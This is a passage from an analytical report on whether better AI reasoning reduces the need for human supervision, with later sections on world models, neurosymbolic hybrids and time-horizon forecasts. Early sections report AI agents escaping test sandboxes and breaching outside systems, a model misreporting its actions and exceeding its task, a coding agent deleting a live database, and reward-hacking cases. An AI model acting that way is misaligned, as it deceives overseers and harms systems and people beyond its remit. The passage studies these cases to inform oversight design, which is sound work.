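An agent that considers 10 plans has about a 1% chance of finding the loophole, compared with 63% for 1,000 plans and 99% for 5,000. If the loophole scores better than honest work, the agent that searches most thoroughly will almost always use it. A model that reasons well doesn't search at random, so it would probably find the loophole after fewer plans. It would also find better honest plans, but they would still score lower than the loophole. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks fits this pattern.

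A system can also learn the wrong aim from a reward that seemed right in training. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which Langosco and colleagues trained agents to navigate and then changed the environment. The agents could still navigate, but they pursued something that had merely coincided with the reward during training, so better navigation would only have taken them to the wrong place faster.

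### Agents that went beyond their permissions

In 2026, agents from more than one developer acted without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test, compromised outside accounts and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

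In September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train without internet access got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and that it stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it worked on further precautions.

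These incidents happened in tests or training, so they don't show how often a customer's agent would do the same. Some may also have resulted more from badly set limits than from an agent's aims. But ordinary products have had similar failures. Li and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database without permission during a freeze on code changes in 2025.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back.

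The same model had become better at finishing hard tasks instead of giving up. Digital Trends reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent that can't open a file might stop, ask for access or look for another way in. Training that rewards finishing the job could easily favour looking for another way in.

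The inaccurate reports are a particular problem for supervisors. A clerk who reads an agent's end-of-day summary learns only what the agent included, so the company also needs a log that the agent can't edit.

### Do stronger models follow instructions better?

AI systems sometimes fail to do what a person wanted because they misunderstand what that is, and better reasoning should reduce those failures. An agent that marks invoices as disputed may not realise that the company wants to keep its suppliers. An agent that reasons better might work that out, or ask. Claude Code already asks for clarification more often on complex tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra's greater persistence is also an improvement of this kind, because people usually want an agent to finish the job.

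The Off-Switch Game, a mathematical model that Li and colleagues cite, gives a reason for a system with the right aims to accept supervision. Suppose a system aims to do what its user wants, but is unsure about a particular action. It estimates a 70% chance that the action would do the user 10 units of good and a 30% chance that it would do 20 units of harm. If it acts without asking, the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the user always judges correctly, the system should ask, because the user would allow the action only when it is good, and the average would be 0.7 × 10 = 7.

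A more confident system has less reason to ask the user before acting. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting alone is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9. But if the user also misjudges one case in 20, asking is worth only about 9.4, so the system does better by acting alone. That choice is fine if the system's confidence is justified. But a system with the wrong aim could be just as confident, and a supervisor would want to know which kind of system it was.

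Tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI did release, suggest that greater ability doesn't guarantee restraint. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rates at 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. Part of the increase may be due to skill, because these rates count completed attacks and Sol may have tried some that failed.

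One shelved model and one simulation can't establish that stronger models generally follow instructions worse, and OpenAI may find and fix the cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's problems. But both cases count against the idea that better reasoning automatically brings good behaviour. A model could understand what people want and still act against their interests.

Doubts about a system's aims are a good reason to monitor it, limit its access and keep the ability to stop it. They don't require a person to approve each output, unless the harm would be done before anyone could react. In September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, but an agent with access to a bank account could do a lot of damage in that time. Some actions therefore need approval in advance, such as paying a new account or deleting a database.

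### Should people understand a decision before it takes effect?

Even a system with the right aims might make decisions that nobody else understands. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, Sahai (2026) imagines an AI system that designs a new kind of nuclear fusion plant. The plant would produce a terawatt of electricity, about as much as a thousand large power stations, and robots are ready to build it. But no one has ever run anything like it, so there is no operating record to rely on.

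Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, wants communities of people to understand why the plant's design works and why they should trust its safety before they approve construction. The AI might prove that the plant is safe, but a proof applies only to a model of the plant. If the model assumes that a wall can withstand more heat than it can, the wall may fail even if the proof is valid. People would need to understand the model, the experiments behind it and how uncertain it is.

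He sees no reason for people to repeat by hand what an AI system can do more reliably, even when the work is proving a safety guarantee. He cites Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that human involvement doesn't always improve a decision. He wants many more people to be able to understand such work, with research groups spending a term or a year on one set of ideas.

Sahai takes seriously the objection that AI systems could also handle the questions about the model and then decide whether to build the plant. He answers that people should keep the ability to consider alternatives and decide what kind of world to build. Better reasoning can't refute this because it is a value, not a claim about what AI can't do, though somebody who mainly wants cheap electricity may not share it. If the plant turns out to be safe, a year of study will also have delayed its benefits. And the groups would use AI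 systems to study the ideas, so they would need a way to tell when those systems were misleading them.

His argument supports having a person approve one enormous and unfamiliar project before it goes ahead, but it gives little reason for a person to approve each invoice.

Tao himself makes the more practical argument that the amount of automation people can usefully apply depends on how strict their checking is, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that he thinks AI has made ideas so easy to generate that checking them is now the bottleneck. Proof assistants, which are programs that verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, can do some of that checking. Tao also considers people essential because AI's performance is uneven, a reason that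 would weaken if AI became more consistent.

At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Terence Tao argued that mathematicians need to ask what their field is for (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). A proof assistant can't answer that question for them, however good it is at checking proofs.

### Does a system need a person to check its aims?

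*The Ineliminable Anchor* describes human judgement as a structural requirement of any AI system that serves human purposes. Li and colleagues use "anchor" to mean a point where outside information or a standard set by people enters the system.

They first argue that a monitor is limited by the record it reads. If two runs of an agent leave identical records, but the agent kept to its goal in only one, a monitor that reads only the record has to give both runs the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. For example, someone who reads only a paper's list of references can't tell a real source from a well-formatted invention. Li and colleagues cite an audit that found that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 referred to a work that didn't exist.

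This is a good argument for outside information, but a person doesn't have to supply it. A program can look up the references. Li and colleagues agree that software can do routine checks once somebody has validated it.

They also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will keep to its goal forever. The proof relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable: no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Developers may still be able to prove that one particular system keeps to its goal, or that it will do so for the next hour. There is also no proof that people can do what the algorithm can't. The result is a reason to keep checking a system while it runs, whether a person or a machine does the checking.

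Li and colleagues use the pⁿ formula for long tasks to work out how often to check an agent's work. If each unit of work has at least a 95% chance of being correct, and a company wants at least a 50% chance of reaching the next check without an error, the agent can do 13 units between checks. More reliable models need less frequent checking, and the number of units between checks grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%.

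Checking an agent's work more often isn't always better. In Li and colleagues' example, an agent does 100 units of work at 95% accuracy, and each check catches and corrects an error 99% of the time. The chance that at least one check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8% with a check every 13 units, compared with at most 1% with a single check at the end. The extra checks are useful if a mistake could do harm before the end, or if a checker would struggle to fix 100 units of work at once.

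Li and colleagues then match the supervision to the task. For proof checking or reconciling payments, people write and review the specification in advance, and the system can then run with almost no human checks. For a recommendation system, people audit samples. Long, open-ended jobs need checks along the way and before any irreversible step. For research agendas and government policy, AI can analyse the options, but people keep the authority to choose. For medical decisions and court judgments, a person signs off if the rules require someone to be accountable.

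Li and colleagues consider authority over goals the part of human oversight that can't be eliminated. That conclusion largely follows from their assumptions, because they consider only systems that serve human purposes and define the goal as one that a person or institution has authorised. Better reasoning can't give a system that authority, but a company could set the goal once, review it every year and have no one approve the outputs in between.

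Somebody would still have to answer for those outputs. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip, which the airline's rules didn't allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline responsible, even though none of its staff had approved the message. Having a person sign each message wouldn't have made anyone more accountable unless that person had the time and information to check it. Li and colleagues warn that a signer who can't check the message may just become a scapegoat.

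### How much control is enough?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), all then at Hugging Face, argue that AI agents' autonomy should be limited however capable they are. (The lead author is Margaret Mitchell, not Melanie Mitchell.) They call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond the constraints people have set. One level below that, an agent chooses which functions to use and in what order, but only from those its developers have provided.

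Many coding agents already write and run new code. Whether they count as fully autonomous depends on the constraints their environment places on them. An agent that can run any program inside a sealed test environment is still constrained, though the 2026 incidents show that an agent may find a gap in those constraints.

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed how more autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that the risks to people grow as they give up control. Better reasoning would reduce some of those risks, such as errors that build up over many steps, but it would do less about others. An agent with access to a bank account can empty it, and an agent that reads private messages can leak them, however well it reasons. Criminals may also try to take control of an agent by feeding it instructions, and a highly capable agent would be more useful to them.

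They find no clear benefit in full autonomy, although they write in their review that assistance and efficiency can increase with it. The review is qualitative and doesn't measure how much risk each step adds. Its best example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the mistake. The incident is a strong case for a human decision before an irreversible act. It also fits Li and colleagues' argument, because the people had a second source to compare with the first.

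But Mitchell and colleagues recommend semi-autonomous systems with clear boundaries and reliable ways for people to override them. They don't propose that a human approve every action, and in most cases a person on the loop could override the system when needed.

The mathematician Po-Shen Loh reaches a similar conclusion from a broader argument. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026), he observes that no species vastly more capable than another has ever let the weaker one control its future, and infers that people must stay in charge of AI in every field. The comparison is loose, because no species designed another the way developers train AI systems, but the lack of a precedent is still a reason for caution. Loh doesn't ask people to do all the work themselves, and he accepts AI that works faster than they can as long as they can still steer it.

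### When the law requires a person

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As Li and colleagues summarise it, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations and stop it.

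For most systems, Article 14 requires that human intervention be possible, and a person on the loop could meet that requirement. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In general, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

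California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, requires a person in the loop for some decisions. According to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker from 1 July 2027. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output. This is narrower than a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone, which is how CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the law. The law doesn't define "primarily", so courts will probably have to.

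The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports that an employee is often absent. A reviewer checks her file and finds that she is on legally protected leave, so the employer can't dismiss her based on the report. The software may have reasoned well from the timecards, but they didn't show why she was absent.

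However, the law lets the reviewer use either the data behind the output or other evidence. A reviewer who looked only at the same timecards would see the same absences and might well confirm the mistake. Li and colleagues describe this problem in software monitors that read the same record, and it applies equally to people.

Other new California laws protect particular professions. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that hospitals and clinics may not let AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. Another law stops lawyers from handing core work entirely to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*.

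Legal duties remain when a model improves unless legislators change them, as Utah did to allow its prescription pilots. Legislators might do so if systems get better, depending on why they passed the law. Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced the No Robo Bosses Act, told reporters that automated systems were prone to errors, bias and misjudgements. That objection could be overcome with good enough evidence. But his office also quotes him as saying that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans", an objection that a lower error rate wouldn't address.

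## Which new algorithms are proposed, and what have they shown?

Better reasoning would leave people with fewer errors to catch, though it wouldn't remove every reason for supervision. Some of the best-known AI researchers think developers won't achieve better reasoning just by training larger LLMs. They disagree about what to build instead, and several have founded companies to pursue their own approaches.

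### What do the critics think is missing?

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found a start-up, AMI Labs. Transformer quotes him as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He thinks a system needs a model of how the world works to predict the effects of its actions.

Ilya Sutskever calls the years from 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, and says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He is calling for new ideas in general. He has also sided with Dwarkesh Patel, who stresses that LLMs lack the ability to learn on the job.

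The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that even reasoning models fail on problems that differ too much from their training data. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he recommends hybrids in which neural networks recognise patterns and older kinds of program help with planning and reasoning.

In *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet, who designed the original ARC test, compares a trained model to a database that never changes. An LLM has stored a huge number of small programs for processing text, and it can retrieve and blend them, but it can't write a new one when it encounters something unfamiliar. In his view, whether an LLM can solve a problem depends on how familiar the problem is, not how complex it is. For example, he says a neural network might need tens of thousands of trial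 launches to land a rocket on the moon, while people can work out the physics and succeed within a few.

Leading models' success on ARC-AGI-2, where each task has its own rule, is hard to reconcile with the strong form of this claim. A model that writes and runs new code for each problem comes close to what Chollet asks for, though he says that models can't build new programs "on their own". Developers built such models by adding reinforcement learning and tools to the same kind of network.

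Demis Hassabis, the head of a leading AI company, is less certain than any of them. Transformer reports that he thinks existing techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation", and that he sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

### World models

A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. Many such models predict the next image, pixel by pixel. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description instead. A robot picking up a cup needs to predict where the cup will be, but not how every leaf outside the window will move.

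In outline, it works like this:

1. An encoder network turns an observation x into a short list of numbers, the state s = E(x).
2. A predictor network takes the state and a possible action a, and predicts the next state, P(s, a).
3. Training reduces the gap between that prediction and E(x′), the state computed from what really happened next.

If an encoder turned every observation into the same numbers, the predictions would be perfect but useless, so developers have to add a safeguard to prevent this.

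Once it has a trained model, an agent can plan without moving. It takes a picture of the goal, g, imagines many sequences of actions, and chooses the one that minimises

distance(predicted final state, E(g))

It can then carry out the first action, look again and plan afresh.

Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of the design, moved objects on command without having seen them before. This generalisation is useful, but planning of this sort still works only for fairly short, specific tasks, which is far from what running an accounts department requires. AMI Labs wants to extend this planning to cause and effect in general, which an agent would need for a job like launching a product in a new market. The company has raised over $1 billion and has no plans yet to earn revenue. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months "every company will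 call itself a world model to raise funding".

Other companies build world models that generate video. AI agents can explore the environments that Google's Genie 3 creates, but only for a few minutes and with few possible actions. World Labs, which makes a rival system, says that a city generated this way can look flawless from above but lose coherence when somebody drives through it. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly where GPT-2 was. If he is right, their modest results may be due more to their small scale than to a flaw in the idea. These models also need first-person video of ordinary activities, which is much harder to collect than text.

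LLMs may already have world models of a sort. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. It developed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. In a later experiment, a model learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but its internal map of the city was full of impossible routes. A company that tested only the directions would have missed this, and might have found out when a closed road forced the model off its usual routes.

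### Learning without human examples

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, wants systems to learn entirely from their own experience. His best evidence is AlphaZero, a 2017 program that started with only the rules of each game it played and learned by playing against itself. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had studied human games of go. AlphaZero then beat Stockfish, a leading chess program.

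AlphaZero's network looks at a position and gives each possible move a probability, p, along with an estimate of the final result, v. A search then explores what could follow from the likeliest moves, and usually ends up with better choices than the network's first guesses. After the game, training changes the weights to reduce

error = (z − v)² − Σ π × log p

where z is the actual result and π is the share of the search's attention that each move received. If the network gave a move a 10% chance and the search favoured it 80% of the time, the network will rate similar moves more highly in future. A better network then makes the next search better. People supply no examples at any point, so their skill doesn't set a limit. RLVR, by contrast, usually refines a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

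Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 and has no product yet. He wrote that generative language, video and code "will succeed in my absence", so he isn't predicting that LLMs will fail.

Learning from experience suits chess unusually well because the rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games quickly, and each game has a clear result. An agent could practise with accounting software in a similar way, but no simulator can reliably predict how an annoyed supplier will react to a late payment. The method also requires a great deal of experience. Waymo's software has driven over 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, and its cars still occasionally drive in circles, while a teenager in Florida can qualify for a licence after 50 supervised hours. AlphaZero's skill at chess wouldn't help it fold a protein. Only the learning method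 carries over, so an agent would have to start again with each new job unless Silver finds a way for one system to learn them all.

Success with these algorithms might even increase the need for supervision. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game learned to score by circling and collecting points instead of finishing the race. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told Transformer that LLMs pick up roughly normal human values from their training text, and that the industry may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising them first. A system trained only on rewards would not start with those values.

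### Neural networks with a planner or a judge

A symbolic program works with explicit facts and rules, such as "the red block is on the blue one". In the 1970s, researchers built symbolic medical programs by writing out doctors' knowledge as hundreds of if-then rules, which left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network, which interprets input or proposes answers, with a symbolic program that makes plans or checks the network's output.

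机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) presents the view of Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main authors, that the program's most famous move shows what LLMs lack. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that its own network estimated a professional would choose about once in 10,000 times. The network's intuition alone would have rejected the move, but the search explored thousands of continuations and found that it led to a better position. Graepel says that a chain of thought only extends an LLM's intuition and has no independent mechanism to test it.

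Graepel proposes a system that keeps an explicit record of which claims are established, in doubt or ruled out. An LLM would suggest the next step, and a separate judge would change the record only when the evidence supported the change. Graepel has left Google DeepMind to start a company to build this system. LeCun praised his argument and said that real reasoning has to involve search.

David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, replied that Graepel's complaints about LLMs apply equally to people, who also can't display their beliefs for inspection and often make up their explanations afterwards. Graepel answered that people reason well only with pen and paper and the discipline of the scientific method. Duvenaud said that an LLM with similar tools should then count as reasoning too. Graepel's own design gives an LLM such tools, so they may disagree more about what counts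 as reasoning than about what to build.

### The Tufts robot study

The most widely discussed recent evidence for hybrids comes from Tufts University. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a hybrid with π0 on the Tower of Hanoi, played with blocks by a simulated robot arm. π0 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

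The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking. Software inferred the rules from these demonstrations and wrote them in a planning language. An ordinary planning program then worked out the moves, and small neural networks carried them out. The researchers trained π0 on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games, and its only instruction was to play Towers of Hanoi. They also trained a second version of π0 that received a correct plan, one command at a time.

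| Task | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one block | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Three-block game | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four-block game | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Training the hybrid took 34 minutes, compared with more than a day and a half for π0, and used about one-eightieth of the energy.

Most of the gap between π0 and the hybrid on three blocks seems to have little to do with reasoning, although Marcus says the study vindicates Apple's puzzle paper. The three-block game takes seven moves. With an 87% chance of getting each move right, π0 would finish about 38% of games (0.87⁷), close to the 34% it managed. The hybrid's 99% per move gives 93%, close to its 95%. The match is rough because π0's failures clustered near the start of the game, but Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of the failures to imprecise movements rather than choosing the wrong order, and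 giving π0 a correct plan didn't help.

The four-block game is better evidence for the hybrid. By the same arithmetic, π0 should have finished about 12% of games, but it finished none, apparently because it repeated the movements it had learned for three blocks. The hybrid could plan for a fourth block because it had explicit rules. It also had more help, since people had labelled the links between its demonstrations and specified the starting position and the goal.

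A company also wouldn't use π0 for planning. When the researchers gave GPT-5 pictures of the start and the goal and explained the rules, 84% of its plans were the best possible and the other 16% were invalid. That isn't reliable enough for a factory, but a program could check each plan and have GPT-5 replace any invalid one.

Other hybrids have done well. *NS-VLA* (2026) reports that adding symbolic structure to a vision-language-action model raised success on a real robot arm from 40% to 60%, with 100 trials for each system. In *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), a Gemini model reads the facts from a picture and a search program finds the plan, which works much better than having a model plan directly from the picture. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes fairly small open models that beat larger ones with the help of tree search and explicit rules. In the last two, the network that reads the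 scene is related to the models that the critics want to move beyond, and the symbolic part is a tool attached to it.

Yuan Cao, who runs Unreasonable Labs, says that LLMs can't produce truly new ideas without a symbolic procedure. His company says an engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and got a successful design based on a butterfly's wing. Two journalists from the publication Transformer then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and thought its design looked similar, though neither is an engineer. Scientists have published work on such structures for decades, so both systems could have recalled their designs from that work.

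### Small networks that loop

An LLM gets more computing time by writing more text, such as a chain of thought. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call chains of thought a "crutch" and propose replacing them with a recurrent network, which repeats the same calculation on its own internal numbers before it answers. Several of the researchers work for Sapient Intelligence, the company behind the model.

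The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a fast module and a slow one. The fast module updates its state at every step, using the question and the slow module's current state. The slow module updates only once every few steps. The idea comes from brain regions that work at different speeds.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified this into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which won first place among the papers in a 2025 competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It uses a single network with two layers:

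1. The model starts with the question x, a provisional answer y and some working notes z, all in the form of numbers.
2. The network updates z six times, using x, y and z.
3. It then updates y once, using y and the new z.
4. The model goes through the two updating steps three times in all, which makes one cycle, and runs up to 16 cycles.

That is up to 336 passes through the network (7 × 3 × 16). During training, the model must answer after each cycle, and the software then corrects the model's weights.

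These are the percentages of problems each model solved. The mazes require the shortest path, and the LLMs had no tools.

| Model | Weights | Hard Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5–19 million | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
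| o3-mini (high setting) | Undisclosed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 3.0 |

These scores are high for such small networks, and they seem repeatable. *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) retrained TRM from its public code and got 84.1% on Sudoku and 84.7% on the mazes. But the version that did best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes, so even two kinds of grid puzzle needed different designs.

The models also trained on more data than the headlines suggested. Wang and colleagues advertise that HRM needs only 1,000 training examples. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) followed their procedure for Sudoku, which adds 1,000 rearranged versions of each puzzle, for a total of 1,001,000. Sudoku puzzles are easy to rearrange because the rules determine which changes are harmless, but nobody can safely generate variations of a legal dispute in the same way.

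### What drove the scores?

The foundation behind the ARC tests ran HRM on tasks that the public hadn't seen. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The analysts then changed one part of the system at a time to see what mattered:

- They replaced the fast and slow modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, and the score came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's.
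- They varied how often the model could revise its answer. Allowing one revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.
- They removed every training task except the ones in the test, and the score fell only from 41% to 31%.

HRM's performance therefore owed a lot to repeated revision and little to its brain-inspired design. The third result needs explaining, because HRM trains on the solved examples from the tasks it will be tested on, though not on the test answers. This is fair, since LLMs see the same examples in their prompts. But HRM identifies each task by a code it learned in training, so it can't attempt a new task until somebody retrains it. TRM has task codes too, as *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) points out.

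In one respect, these networks do what Chollet wants, because they build something new for each problem. ARC Prize describes the method as training a network's weights to represent a program that solves the task. But that training took HRM over nine hours for 100 tasks.

The comparison with LLMs is out of date. Even in Jolicoeur-Martineau's own results, Grok 4 beat TRM on both tests, scoring 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Leading LLMs have since reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, more than ten times TRM's score. Yet *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (October 2026) still cites DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as evidence that reasoning LLMs struggle with these tests.

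The zeros for Sudoku also come from early 2025. In TechRadar's *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs*, the chief executive of Pathway, which sells an alternative to transformers, cites them to argue for moving beyond transformers. The article concedes that an LLM that can run code may write a Sudoku solver, but says this hands the problem off instead of reasoning through it, and won't work where the rules are vague. The point about vague rules is fair, but Sudoku's rules are exact, so success at Sudoku is no evidence that a looping network would do better where rules are vague.

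Looping networks would also give supervisors less to read. People can read a chain of thought, though it may misrepresent how a model reached its answer, whereas TRM's intermediate reasoning consists only of lists of numbers. Graepel wants reasoning that people can audit, and looping networks would make that harder.

### Do any of these do something LLMs can't?

Each proposal has beaten an LLM or a related model at something, but none has yet shown a general ability that LLMs with tools lack. AlphaZero masters one game at a time, TRM needs retraining for new puzzles, and V-JEPA 2's robot only moves objects. Marcus himself says the Tufts hybrid is purpose-built and that he would prefer a general system that could work out what each task needs.

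Their clearest advantage is that they can work with little training data or few weights. The Tufts hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations, and TRM has 7 million weights. A company with a narrow, well-defined job and little data might therefore do better with one of them than with a very large model. That could allow some work to be automated without any gain in general reasoning.

Defenders of LLMs reply that scaling keeps working. The publication Transformer finds little hard evidence that it will stop working soon, though the companies doing it are also exploring alternatives in case it does. Google DeepMind is building world models, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer architecture, to study new ones.

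Much of what the critics ask for can also be added to LLMs as tools. LLMs already write code, call search programs and check proofs with proof assistants. The planner in the Tufts hybrid dates from 2003, so if joining such a program to a neural network makes machines reliable, the remaining work is engineering rather than inventing a new algorithm. World models and Silver's programme would be harder to add as tools because they change how a system learns.

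Some people expect AI systems to find the next breakthrough themselves. Small recurrent networks would be a good place to start, because training TRM on Sudoku generally takes less than 36 hours on a single graphics processor, so an agent could try hundreds of variations. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could run that many experiments, but they drew the wrong conclusions from them. Drawing the right conclusions matters because a model can work well for reasons its inventors don't recognize. HRM's inventors credited its two-speed design, but outside analysts found that most of the benefit came from letting the model revise its answers.

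## How soon could systems reason well enough to work unsupervised?

If existing methods are enough, forecasters can measure how fast AI systems have been improving and extrapolate. If a new algorithm is necessary, they have to predict when somebody will discover something that nobody can yet describe, with no trend to extrapolate from. Many published dates mix these two kinds of prediction.

### Extending the trend

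The usual measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a given success rate. In March 2025, METR estimated that the 50% horizon was doubling about every seven months. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave three newer figures. The UK's AI Security Institute published its own estimate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published another in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026).

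| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| AI Security Institute, 80% horizon | 4.2 months |
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 4.5 months |

METR's three figures come from the same data and differ only in the year the trend line starts. A line from 2019 includes the slower years before reasoning models, while one from 2024 leaves them out but is based on fewer models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an April 2026 report that found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, driven by reasoning models. The choice between four months and seven therefore depends partly on whether training in reasoning will keep producing gains at the same rate.

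Epoch's general index of AI capability gives a rough check on how fast the horizon is doubling. Five points on the index correspond to about one doubling, according to Naam in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year by Epoch's count and 16.4 by OpenAI's, which implies doubling times of about 4.3 and 3.7 months.

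The time to reach a longer horizon is

months = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

In May 2026 the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was about 3.1 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 54 times as long, or 5.75 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach a working month in 23 months, around April 2028. If it doubles every seven months, that would take 40 months, until about September 2029.

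The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays the same and that METR's tasks resemble the job in question. It also extends the trend far beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. An agent with an 80% success rate would still fail about one task in five, and if nobody could tell which tasks it had failed, a person would have to check them all.

Requiring a 99% success rate adds years to the wait. Toby Ord's original formula puts the 99% horizon at about 1/22 of the 80% horizon, which is 8 minutes for Mythos Preview. Getting from 8 minutes to a working month takes 10.2 doublings, or 41 months at the faster rate and 72 at the slower one. The wait could be longer, because the formula has overestimated recent models' horizons.

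A month of work can consist of many short tasks, however. An agent that pays invoices does thousands of short jobs, most of them unrelated, so it needs to be very reliable over a few minutes. The 167-hour horizon matters for work that nobody can divide up in advance, such as designing a new product.

### Naam's case that real work is lagging behind

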